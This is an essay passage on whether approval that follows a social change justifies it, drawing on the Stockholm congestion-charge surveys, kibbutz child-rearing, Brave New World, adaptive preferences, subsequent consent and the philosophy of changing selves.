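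The industrialist Robert Owen was much too confident about what his experiment proved. In the early nineteenth century he provided housing and schools for the workers of his Scottish mill village, New Lanark, and the business made large profits. Schliesser points out that Owen didn't share his methods or data, and that the village schools drilled his principles into children from an early age, so their later agreement would have been poor evidence for those principles. Owen nonetheless declared his principles "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances".

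Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, puts less weight on any single trial. He would justify a political culture by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. On this view, a successful pilot would support W less strongly than would people's ability, once in W, to keep testing other arrangements, including the old ones.

### The Stockholm trial

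Stockholm tested a congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the centre at busy times, in a trial that few residents could ignore. Researchers surveyed public opinion before, during and after it. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the trial came about. Before the 2002 election, the Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the small Green party to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Opponents were furious about the broken promise and called for a referendum, which they expected to win. The politicians agreed to hold it, but only after the trial.

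The Stockholm trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, up to €6 a day (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). Traffic across the ring settled at about 22 per cent below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent. In September, 53 per cent of voters in the city chose to keep the charges. The new centre-right government, whose parties had opposed the charges, reintroduced them in August 2007.

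Eliasson used six surveys, each with between 1,600 and about 3,000 responses, that asked people how they would vote in a referendum.

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Four months after the charges returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charges established | 67% |
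| 2011 | Charges established | 68% |

Opinion went from about two-thirds against to about two-thirds in favour in six years. Some surveys sampled the whole county and others only the city, but Eliasson found that support was about 3 percentage points higher in the city, far too little to explain the change.

The referendum result depended on who voted. About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held votes, which had no legal force. Adding those votes to the city's gives a majority against the charges, but this total is misleading because only municipalities where polls had already shown a majority against the charges held a vote.

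### What people believed about the charges

The promised improvements arrived in Stockholm, but Eliasson found that people's beliefs about them changed much less than their support for the charges did. Seeing the charges work may therefore explain only part of the change in support. That explanation would fit the typical course of opinion that the transport researcher Phil Goodwin describes, in which support falls as drivers learn the details of a scheme and recovers as the improvements arrive.

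A small example shows how he separated the two. Suppose 40 per cent of people think a toll reduces congestion, and 70 per cent of those people support it, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Total support is:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

If the toll starts and the share of believers rises to 50 per cent, while support within each group stays the same, the total becomes:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

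A 10-point rise in belief has produced only a 5-point rise in support, so any further increase in support must come from people who changed their verdict without changing their belief. Eliasson made this calculation with twelve groups, defined by people's beliefs about the charges' effects and by how much the charges affected them personally. Changes in the sizes of these groups explained little of the rise in support.

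Instead, support had risen within every group. Among people who thought the charges had some benefits, it rose from a low of 35 per cent to a peak of 77 per cent. Even among those who thought the charges had no effect, it more than tripled from its lowest point. By 2011, belief in the benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, and the share of respondents who said the charges had no effect on congestion was higher than ever, but support stayed high.

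Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. In any one year, people who paid often were more hostile than people without a car. But support followed the same U-shaped curve in both groups, and among frequent payers it rose from 15 per cent to 53 per cent.

These belief questions were coarse. Someone who called an improvement "large" in 2006 might have described the same improvement as "some benefits" in 2011, once she was used to clearer roads. A person can also learn things that a question about congestion doesn't measure, such as how easy it is to take the bus. Eliasson's results rule out the simplest account of what people learned, but people may have learned something else.

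### The opinions they forgot

People also reported their own changes of opinion unreliably. Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose from 30 to 49 per cent. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13 per cent said so. Many people had noticed the change in 2006, so by 2007 they had probably forgotten it, although Eliasson concludes that more than half of the change went unnoticed. He compares the result with research on elections, which finds that voters tend to forget they ever held a different view. The surveys questioned different people, so the size of the gap is approximate.

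Drivers' reports of their own behaviour were no better. In 2006 car owners described changes that would have reduced traffic by 5 to 10 per cent, but private car trips across the ring had fallen by around 30 per cent. Drivers had not noticed about three-quarters of the reduction they were making. Their forecasts before the trial had been similarly low, while a standard transport model predicted a 17 per cent fall in peak-hour traffic across the ring, close to the actual fall of 19 per cent.

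People who judge a new world after trying it have to compare it with their old one, and they must rely on memory for one of the two. A woman who returns from the pilot town may say she always liked the idea of sharing her children, even though her letters from the first month show that she hated it. Researchers who run a trial should therefore record what people think before it begins and at intervals while it lasts. They should also record what people do. If the woman says she sees her friends as often as ever, her diary may be more accurate.

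### Learning, habit or a new frame

Several processes could have changed opinion in Stockholm, and the value of the later verdict as evidence depends on which of them had the largest effect.

Some people probably learned that their fears had been exaggerated. They had expected overcrowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and had found it hard to imagine how they would adapt. Once the charges started, life went on much as before. When the city switched the charges off in August 2006, traffic stayed 5 to 10 per cent lower than in 2005. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that the charges had pushed some drivers into trying alternatives that suited them better than driving. Others may have bought a motorcycle and not wanted to sell it. To the extent that people learned, their later verdict deserves more weight. But Eliasson doubts that relief about exaggerated fears could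 explain such a large rise in support in every group, including people who had no car.

Others may have simply got used to the charges. Before the trial, a driver counts the fee as a loss and the shorter journey as a gain. Afterwards, abolishing the charges would mean losing the shorter journey, and people usually mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. This status quo bias would make her oppose the charges before the trial and defend them afterwards, whatever their merits. If the bias explains most of the change in opinion, people could have come to support a bad toll too.

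The timing of the referendum complicates this account. The charges had stopped about six weeks before the vote, so strictly speaking the status quo was a city without them, and a majority voted to bring them back. After seven months of charges, some voters may still have thought of them as normal, but they had also just seen the traffic return.

Eliasson favours the explanation that people came to think of the charges as a different kind of thing. Drawing on social psychology, he argues that most people had no settled attitude to congestion pricing, so they borrowed one from an issue that seemed similar. Those who associated the charges with taxes or restrictions on freedom opposed them, while those who associated them with protecting the environment supported them. The fight before the trial made the issue a moral one. Some motorists who would hardly ever pay may have turned against the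 charges because the campaign for them seemed hostile to drivers, and many people resented the broken promise.

Those grievances weakened after the referendum because voters had approved the charges, the former opponents had adopted them, and the revenue was going towards a new motorway bypass. Between the 2006 and 2007 surveys, support rose by 12 percentage points while beliefs about the effects stayed the same. This fits Eliasson's account well, but the surveys didn't ask which other issues people had in mind, and he admits that his interpretation is partly speculative.

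Thinking of something differently can make a judgement better or worse. A voter who opposed the charges because of the broken promise was judging how the politicians had behaved, and she could later judge the charges themselves. But another voter may have had a sound objection about fairness and stopped thinking about it when newspapers stopped covering the charges. The share of people who didn't know how they would vote rose from 8 per cent in 2006 to about 20 per cent in the next two surveys, which suggests that some of the calm came from indifference rather than endorsement.

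An advocate of W might cite Stockholm as a precedent for imposing a change and waiting for approval to follow. Eliasson finds this prospect troubling. He quotes his colleague Karin Brundell-Freij, who worries that planners could see that people's preferences are malleable and take this as a mandate to shape them to match the planners' own.

### Other cities

Eliasson cites research showing that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charges, resembled those in Stockholm before the trial. Stockholm's residents were now much more favourable, and of the factors the researchers compared, only their experience of the charges could explain the difference. Surveys in London and in Norway, where Bergen has charged drivers to enter the city since 1986, also found that attitudes improved after charging began.

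In January 2025, New York introduced a toll for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. The table shows results from Siena College polls of registered voters. The December figures come from Newsmax's *Poll* (2025), and the last row comes from Siena College (2025).

| Poll | City voters for and against | State voters for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before the toll | 32% and 56% | 29% and 51% |
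| March 2025 | 42% and 35% | 33% and 40% |
| May 2025 | | 39% and 41% |
| June 2025 | More for than against | 37% and 44% |

The rise in the city looks similar to Stockholm's, but the December and March questions can't have been identical. According to Mass Transit's *NY* (2025), city voters said in March whether they wanted the toll to remain or go, and 23 per cent were in the middle or unsure. The toll hadn't started in December, so nobody could have asked then whether it should remain. Opposition in the city fell by 21 points while support rose by only 10, so many former opponents may have become undecided. By March the Trump administration was also trying to end the toll, and some Democrats may have defended it for that reason. In another poll, reported in TollRoadsNews' *Poll Shows Most New Yorkers Now Support Congestion Pricing*, 59 per cent of state voters wanted the president to let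 the toll continue. That is far higher than any statewide figure in the table, and the wording probably accounts for part of the difference.

The measured gain in support also depends on the starting point. In January 2019, 52 per cent of state residents supported the plan, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). By June 2024, voters were nearly twice as likely to support as to oppose the governor's decision to pause it, according to Brachfeld's *Congestion pricing* (2024). Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) calls the slump in the weeks before such schemes start the "Valley of Political Death". Measuring from this low point exaggerates what a trial achieves. In Stockholm, support rose by 34 points when measured from 2005, but by 25 points when measured from 2004.

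Living with a policy doesn't always produce a majority for it. Eliasson says that politicians in Gothenburg introduced congestion charges in January 2013 because they wanted a funding deal like Stockholm's, although Gothenburg had milder congestion and stronger opposition. In an advisory referendum in September 2014, about 57 per cent voted against the charges, but the city kept them. Support in Stockholm later fell from its peak. Stockholm raised its charges and extended them to a busy bypass in 2016, so people answering later surveys were judging a more expensive scheme than the one they had tried.

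Edinburgh held its vote before trying a congestion charge. In February 2005 about three-quarters of voters rejected the proposal, and the council dropped it. Stockholm would probably have done the same if it had voted that year, when support was at 34 per cent. We can't tell whether Edinburgh's residents would also have changed their minds if they had lived with the charge. Cities that expect a trial to fail may never run one, so the cities with experience of charging may be those where people were most likely to accept it.

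### Trial runs in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning trials themselves. In *The Impact of Trial Runs on the Acceptability of Environmental Taxes* (Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, 2014), participants traded in a laboratory market where each purchase imposed costs on other people. A tax could make the group better off by discouraging harmful purchases, but people tend to vote against such taxes. Participants who had experienced the tax for a trial period were more willing to accept it.

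This is good evidence that a trial can correct a mistake about consequences. The experimenters knew that the tax would raise the group's earnings, and the participants could watch their own earnings change. But everyone played for money, by the same rules, for about an hour. The experiment couldn't change what participants wanted from life, and nobody disputed that more money was better. Judging the example society would involve both changes in what people want from life and disputes about what is better.

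### A trial that lasted for generations

The Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where members owned property together and traditionally received what they needed instead of wages, tried something much closer to the example society. In most of them, children lived and slept in a children's house from infancy, with a night watch to look after them, and spent a few hours with their parents each afternoon. The founders hoped to free women from housework and to raise children who would feel at home in a community of equals.

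Over several decades, one kibbutz after another ended communal sleeping for children and had them sleep in their parents' homes. By the end of the 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. Most kibbutzim have also introduced pay that varies with a member's job.

Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) studied infants while both sleeping arrangements still existed. They found that 48 per cent of those who slept in children's houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those who slept at home. All of the infants spent their days in similar group care, so where they slept was the most likely cause of the difference. However, the study had fewer than 50 infants, and families were not randomly assigned to the arrangements. Secure attachment in infancy is also only one part of a good childhood.

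Many of the kibbutz parents who wanted their children at home had slept in children's houses themselves. Their testimony counts for a lot because it contradicts the expectation that people approve of whatever they grew up with. But the change had other causes too. Families had become richer and could build larger homes, and many kibbutzim fell into serious debt in the 1980s. Members could also compare themselves with other Israelis, and talented ones could earn more by leaving. If no one in the whole society had been paid wages, they would have had nowhere better paid to go, and the arrangement might have lasted longer without being any better for the children.

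The kibbutz case is still a problem for anyone who wants to settle the matter with a short pilot. The founders were enthusiasts and would probably have endorsed communal sleeping if researchers had asked them after ten years. The children of that first decade needed another twenty years before they could decide how to raise children of their own.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo tries to get round the delay by asking people to imagine that they belong to a later generation. *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017), which Saijo co-wrote, reports a test of a version of this in a laboratory game. Groups of three chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that would leave less for later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for those later groups. Sixty per cent of these groups took the smaller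 payment, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

The method has also been used outside the laboratory. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060 and gave advice for the present. Those who imagined living in 2060 gave more weight to problems that would take decades to solve.

This kind of simulated trial can make a person less preoccupied with what she would have to give up. A banker who speaks as a woman of 120 in W, the example society, has to ask what she would complain about, and may notice that nobody there would miss having a mortgage. But he has learned nothing about W by experience. His imaginary woman has his tastes and knows only what he knows, so she will probably repeat his mistakes about how it feels to live there. The participants in the game also had an easier task, because they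 knew that their successors wanted money. The banker is partly trying to find out what the people of W would want.

### What a trial leaves out

A real trial gives people experience, but they know that it will end. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have decided to wait out the Stockholm trial instead of changing how they travelled. A man on two years' leave from his firm can enjoy the pilot town as a long holiday without finding out what it is like to have no career to return to. Knowing that the trial will end can also make W seem worse to him, since he may not bother to make close friends among people he will soon leave.

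Many effects appear slowly. When the pilot town closes after two years, nobody will know what kind of adults its children would have become if they had grown up there. Longer trials help, but they also give people more time to adapt to what they are judging. An evaluator wants residents who have lived in W long enough to know it but still judge it by the standards they brought with them, and the longer she waits, the fewer of them she will find.

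A pilot also depends on the world around it. The residents of a town without wages eat food grown by paid farmers and go to hospitals staffed by paid nurses. If they get tired of one another, they can visit friends elsewhere. Once everyone has made the change, they lose those supports, but they also no longer face the embarrassment of being without a job among people who have one. W could therefore be better or worse than a small piece of it inside A.

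The people who take part are another difficulty. Suppose that 20 per cent of the population would volunteer for the pilot, and that 80 per cent of volunteers endorse it afterwards. If only 30 per cent of the people who stayed at home would have done so, the figure for the whole population is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

An advocate could truthfully report that four in five of the town's residents approve, even though most people would reject W after trying it. Stockholm avoided this problem by applying its charges to volunteers and opponents alike. That was fairly easy because the charges were small, but few people would accept a lottery that assigned families to group child-rearing.

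Stockholm could also switch the charges off before it voted, though traffic didn't quite return to its old level. Some features of W can't be switched off at all. A treatment that extends life to 200 years might be permanent, and parents who regret having shared a child with six other adults can't give her a different childhood. If a trial is itself irreversible, its participants have already made the choice it was supposed to inform.

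### From a toll to a way of life

The Stockholm results are strong evidence that opposition to an unfamiliar policy can fade after people have lived with it. An advocate of W therefore has good reason to ask for a trial before a vote, but not to predict the result.

A congestion charge changes the price of some journeys. Stockholm's residents kept their jobs, families and friends, and they could judge the charges by standards they had held for years, such as whether the roads were clear and the money well spent. Someone who moves to the example society would be judging changes to several of the things people get their standards from. If she comes to approve of it, her approval could have more possible causes than approval in Stockholm did, and the surveys couldn't fully separate even those few.

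Eliasson's account of attitudes gives a further reason for caution. He says an attitude tends to be more stable the more firmly it rests on a person's basic values and the more closely it fits their other opinions. Few people had such attitudes to congestion pricing, which may be why opinion shifted so easily, but most people have them about their children. An advocate should therefore expect a two-year trial to change fewer minds about group child-rearing than about a toll. If it did change most parents' minds, the advocate would need to find out what happened to their earlier conviction that every child is owed two people who put that child first. They might have seen children flourish without two such people, or they might have stopped considering whether children are owed them.

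## When a world shapes the people who approve of it

Nearly everyone in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) approves of the society they live in. The state grows its citizens in bottles, sorts them into five castes, and teaches them in their sleep to be glad of their caste. Nurses give lower-caste babies electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers, so that they will dislike both for life. Adults who feel low take a drug called soma. The director of the hatchery tells visiting students that all conditioning aims to make people like a destiny they can't escape.

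A survey of these citizens would correctly find that they are overwhelmingly satisfied. Most readers still think the society is terrible, and they can think so without supposing that the citizens are lying or secretly unhappy. The hatchery could have made people just as satisfied with almost any society, so their satisfaction is very little evidence that this one is good. The same objection applies to W if growing up there makes people approve of it whatever it is like.

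This objection removes a piece of evidence for W, but it doesn't show that W is bad. Children drilled in their multiplication tables believe that seven eights are fifty-six because of the drilling, and that belief is true. Readers who condemn Huxley's society need to point to something else about it, such as the technicians who starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen to stunt them.

### Sour grapes

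People's wants can also adapt without anyone planning it. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we count only satisfied preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and says it happens without the person's awareness.

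He contrasts sour grapes with deliberately changing one's own wants, as a runner with a ruined knee might do by taking up chess. People who do this usually come to think better of what they can have, while people with sour grapes think worse of what they can't. An interviewer in the example society could listen for this difference. A resident who talks about how she spends her free mornings is more convincing than one who mostly insists that careers were never worth having.

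Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. If someone has learned that one option is better, taking that option away shouldn't by itself change her mind. If a man moves to W, comes to prefer it, returns to A for good, and soon prefers A again, he probably adapted both times.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks the origin of a preference isn't enough to discredit it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she points out that children who want to fly like birds sensibly give up the wish. She is more worried about women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum discounts their earlier acceptance because they lacked central capabilities that she thinks every person is entitled to, which include bodily health and control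 over one's environment.

Her approach works well where people are hungry, but it helps less in judging the example society. Its residents have food and medical care, and the dispute is about whether they lack something else, such as a career or parents of their own. Anyone using a list that included those things would condemn W before asking its residents, while a list without them would give no reason to discount the residents' approval. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures could agree on her list, but nobody from W has joined that discussion.

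Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps a standard of basic flourishing but makes less sweeping judgements about the people who fall short of it. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that were formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that people would probably change if they examined them and their conditions improved. She holds that people with such preferences can still think for themselves. A wife who eats after everyone else may know that she needs more food but have decided that she can't risk losing her husband's goodwill. Khader therefore wants development workers to talk with her before they conclude that her preference is a symptom of deprivation. Outsiders who suspect that the residents of W have adaptive preferences would likewise have to offer them something better and see whether they took it.

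### Approval that comes afterwards

An advocate of W may admit that people today would object to it, but argue that their later approval will justify bringing it about. Philosophers have debated a smaller version of this argument about paternalism. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for her own welfare. Such an act appears to violate her right to be left alone, and Carter justifies it by appeal to her actual consent.

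That consent may come after the interference. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter's condition, which is met if the person explicitly agrees before or after the interference, or if she is disposed to agree afterwards when asked or on learning a relevant fact. Gerald Dworkin had earlier described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom.

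In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) answers most objections to subsequent consent by arguing that consent given in advance has the same problems. Peter Gardner observed that adults remember their schooldays too fondly. Chwang replies that people also view the future too favorably. Van De Veer objected that lightning might kill the person before she could consent, which would make the morality of interfering with her depend on luck. Chwang compares this to a surgeon tricked into believing that a patient agreed to an operation. If a reasonable expectation of consent excuses the surgeon, it should also excuse someone who expects consent later.

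Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a traveller out, so she misses a plane that explodes. She may be very glad they did it and still think they wronged her. Chwang says consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. By this standard, a resident can be glad to live in W without excusing the people who forced it on her parents. She couldn't excuse them on her parents' behalf in any case.

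Brainwashing is harder for Chwang to deal with. He says that the opinion someone had before she was brainwashed counts for more than the one she has afterwards. But children raised in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so for them he relies on the difference between brainwashing, which bypasses a person's reason, and ordinary upbringing, which doesn't. He admits that he leaves this difference vague. This is a serious gap for an advocate of W, because after a generation nearly all of W's residents will have come to approve of it by growing up in it, as those children did with the cult.

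John Rawls gives an example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) in which later approval seems worthless as a justification. Two people of sound mind hold opposite religious beliefs, and some psychological process could convert each to the other's view. Both would come to accept their new beliefs sincerely, but Rawls says we still may not force the process on them. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Rawls dismisses later acceptance too quickly. If the process simply implants the acceptance, it justifies nothing. But if a person's new values develop over time and she can defend them independently, she may have good reasons to accept what happened. The fact that the process caused those values doesn't rule this out, because every value has some cause.

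The approval may also not last. Tziporah Kasachkoff asks what we should say if the person is grateful at first but later regrets what happened. For a single rescue, this may not matter much. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if we pull a man back from an unsafe bridge and he condemns us for it, we were still justified unless we knew he would object, but we may not interfere again. The planners of W could not stop interfering so easily, because the residents would go on living in the world the planners had built.

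### Glad whichever way it goes

People's later approval can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated them. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows this with a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a child. She knows that she would love the child and be glad she'd had him, and her gladness would be reasonable, but she should still wait until she is older. Yet the same reasoning seems fine when Harman decides to stay in and work on a paper because tomorrow she will be glad she did.

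Harman says the girl's argument relies on a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or to evaluate. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and a person can therefore treat a better-informed later self as an expert. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom a person loves. The mother can reasonably prefer the life with her son because she loves him, even if she admits that her life would have gone better had she waited. The girl doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason.

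If the girl waits and has a different son in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman thinks she can still choose wrongly, since having a child at fourteen would be unreasonable. In Harman's view, expecting to be glad of a choice is normally good evidence that it is right, but several things can undermine that evidence. The gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading information. It might also come from love for particular people, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

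The last two would affect almost everyone in W. A 120-year-old woman who was born there owes her friends, her children and most of her character to W. She can't easily wish that W had never existed, and we would think it odd if she did. Even if her schools taught the case against W fairly, she would still have these reasons to be glad that W exists. But they are not reasons for anyone in A to build it.

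R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that such attachments affect how people can judge the past. To affirm something unconditionally is to prefer, on balance, that it happened, and Wallace thinks this commits a person to affirming whatever was necessary for it. The mother who affirms her son's life can't wish, all things considered, that she had waited, even though her decision was still unwise. Similarly, people who are attached to comfortable lives that depended on injustice may be committed to affirming the injustice, which Wallace finds disturbing. One could reply that loving somebody doesn't require a preference about the whole history that produced them. But if Wallace is even partly right, the descendants of people who met in a war that created W will be drawn to affirm the war, and their affirmation won't be evidence that it was worth fighting.

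Howard proposes to compare the attitudes people would have under each option. She tells a story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The clown blesses his father for it. The father could have predicted this, but he could also have predicted that a son with sound legs would be glad to have them. The clown's gratitude is less reliable, because breaking his legs took away many of the lives he could have led, and his gratitude may be a way of coping with what was left. Howard doesn't have to say that a clown's life is worse than another, so a clown could accept her argument.

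Howard disagrees with Harman about another case, in which hearing parents decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman believes that deafness is worse than hearing, while Howard thinks we lack sufficient reason to say so. The child would probably be glad of either decision, so Howard concludes that the parents have to decide on other grounds.

### The same doubt about A

An advocate of W can reply that people in A were shaped too. The carpenter learned to take pride in earning his living because his father earned one and his neighbours looked down on men who didn't. A forty-year-old who thinks 200 years is too long has spent her life among people who expect to die at about eighty. *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012) sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that nobody can begin to choose a character without already having one, and that upbringing inevitably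 supplies much of it. If shaping disqualifies the residents' approval of W, it seems to disqualify the refusals from A as well.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't support W. If we ignore both groups, W loses its supporters as well as its opponents. The shaping also need not be equally strong in both worlds. Parents, churches, employers and films in A teach people conflicting things, and many people grow up disliking A, so growing up there evidently doesn't guarantee approval.

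It helps to ask how surprising each verdict would be. Suppose that most people in either world prefer their own with a probability of 95 per cent if it is the better one, and 85 per cent if it is the worse one. When W's residents prefer W, the likelihood ratio is:

0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.1

This hardly changes the odds that W is better. If they prefer A, the ratio is:

0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.33

That cuts the odds to a third. People who reject the world that formed them are much more informative than people who approve of it. The table multiplies the ratios for the two groups, assuming they judge independently.

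| People in A prefer | People in W prefer | Odds that W is better are multiplied by | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | 3.4 | W, since the people of A chose it despite their upbringing |
| A | A | 0.3 | A, since even the people W formed would rather leave it |
| A | W | 1 | Neither world; each group may only be used to its own |
| W | A | 1 | Neither world; each group may be idealising the other's |

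Some kibbutz parents who had grown up in children's houses wanted their own children at home. Their verdict is informative because they rejected the arrangement that had shaped them. People may also prefer whichever world they are not in. Howard's example is Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. If both worlds produce people like Milo, a planner should look for what they miss in each before moving anyone.

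Huxley's society falls in the third row, because his citizens prefer their world and his readers prefer their own. If the hatchery makes approval equally certain whether the society is good or bad, the citizens' approval has a ratio of 1. The readers' preference then multiplies the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.9, which counts only slightly against his society. These preferences therefore can't explain why most readers are so sure that the society is bad, and the readers are relying instead on what it does to people.

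The figures are invented, and the two groups might share a mistake. People in A and W could all prefer W because the same flattering films about it are popular in both. The calculation also treats approval as evidence that a world is good, not as what makes it good.

### Which changes to trust

The residents' approval would be better evidence if they could easily have disapproved. Several features of W might show that they could have, though Huxley's novel contains counterexamples to most of them.

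Residents may know how they came to have their values and still approve of their world. Korsgaard's test requires this knowledge, and Feinberg says that an authentic person can examine her opinions and change them for reasons of her own. In *Brave New World*, the director explains the conditioning openly to his students, and Bernard Marx, an expert on sleep-teaching, can work out how many repetitions it took to teach his friends their favourite sayings. Hardly anyone approves less as a result, because people judge the conditioning by values that it gave them. Secrecy is still a bad sign, since planners who hide their methods probably doubt that people would still approve if they knew about them.

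Residents could also get to know other ways of living. Huxley's Lenina visits a reservation where people still marry, give birth and grow old. She is disgusted and afterwards takes enough soma to sleep for many hours. A short visit mostly tests the reactions a person arrives with. The residents of W would learn more from people who had been happy in A and could explain what they liked about it.

Freedom to leave is easier to observe. Elster suggests that if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, her wish to do it can't come from having no alternative. But an open border doesn't make leaving cheap. The woman of 120 would have to give up friends she has known for a century and arrive in A without a trade. Departures can also distort the figures. Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents approve of W and 200 of the 300 who don't approve emigrate. Approval among those who remain is then:

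700 ÷ 800 = 87.5%

Approval of W was 70 per cent before the emigrants left, and it rose without anyone changing their mind. Huxley's rulers produce the same effect by sending people who can't fit in to remote islands. A fair survey of W would have to include the emigrants.

The most demanding requirement is that people came to approve of W through reasons and not through conditioning. Both Chwang and Howard rely on something like this. The requirement must allow for values that residents weren't argued into, because nobody acquires their first values through argument, and adults often change theirs through friendship or novels. It is more useful to ask whether residents' approval would change if their reasons turned out to be false. Some parents in the example society might say that group child-rearing is good because a child always has someone to turn to. If a study found that their children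 were lonelier than children with two parents, they should become less confident. If no finding of this kind ever changed anyone's opinion, an outsider would have good reason to think the approval had some other source.

### Weighing present and future selves

Someone in A who is satisfied that W's residents approve for good reasons still has to decide whether to join them. She may expect to come to love a life she now thinks is wrong. Derek Parfit describes a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think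 of him as having ceased to exist.

When he does ask, years later, his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged one can't release her from it. On this view, her husband's later approval of keeping the land counts for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Chan about religious conversion, in which even infinite happiness doesn't benefit a non-believer if the believer who enjoys it would no longer be him in the relevant sense. But the young Russian also had earlier selves. At twelve he may have looked forward to owning the estates, and he doesn't let that earlier wish override his decision to give them away.

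In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist denies the present self this authority. He argues that what matters for a person's own good is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. The carpenter should therefore compare how he would feel about W while living in W with how he would feel about A while living in A. His present distaste for a life without wages matters only as part of the life he is living now.

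This has the advantage that nobody's values count for more merely because he holds them when he decides. But it seems to favour any change that makes a person sufficiently pleased with the result. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses an example adapted from Richard Arneson. A happy man who loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that will make him stop caring about all of them. He will want only to read about science, and will be even happier. Rawls complained that theories which recommend such a pill treat us as "bare persons", who would give up any attachment for greater satisfaction.

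According to the essay, attitudes created by the pill shouldn't outweigh the ones the man already has. If he refuses it, the new attitudes never exist, so he isn't neglecting anybody's wishes. This reasoning lets the man refuse the pill, but it would also protect preferences that people formed because they had few options. A woman who has always accepted going hungry could reject a better life on the same grounds, even though her new attitudes would be healthier.

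Pettigrew takes a position between these views in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He gives some weight to the values of past, present and future selves, and recommends the option with the highest weighted total. In a simplified form:

V(option) = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(future) × U(future)

Each U is the value one self gives to the option, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the carpenter's past and present selves both rate A at 70 and W at 30. His future self will rate A at 65 if he stays and W at 90 if he goes.

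| Weights for past, present and future | Value of A | Value of W | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 68 | 54 | A |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 66.5 | 72 | W |

The two rows use the same facts and ratings but different weights. W comes out ahead when the future self has more than about 62 per cent of the weight. The young Russian would give his future self none of the weight, while Bykvist's rule gives him nearly all of it.

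Philosophers disagree about how to set the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most people favour their present and near-future selves and hardly consider their past ones. Sullivan argues that we shouldn't discount any period because it is distant, and Boonin that past preferences matter too. Giving every year of life equal weight sounds fair, but has a surprising consequence for the example society. At forty, the carpenter has lived half of an 80-year life but only a fifth of a 200-year one. His future self therefore gets 50 per cent of the weight if he stays and 80 per cent if he goes:

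V(A) = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 65 = 67.5

V(W) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78

Part of W's advantage comes from adding 120 years in which W itself has shaped the carpenter's opinion.

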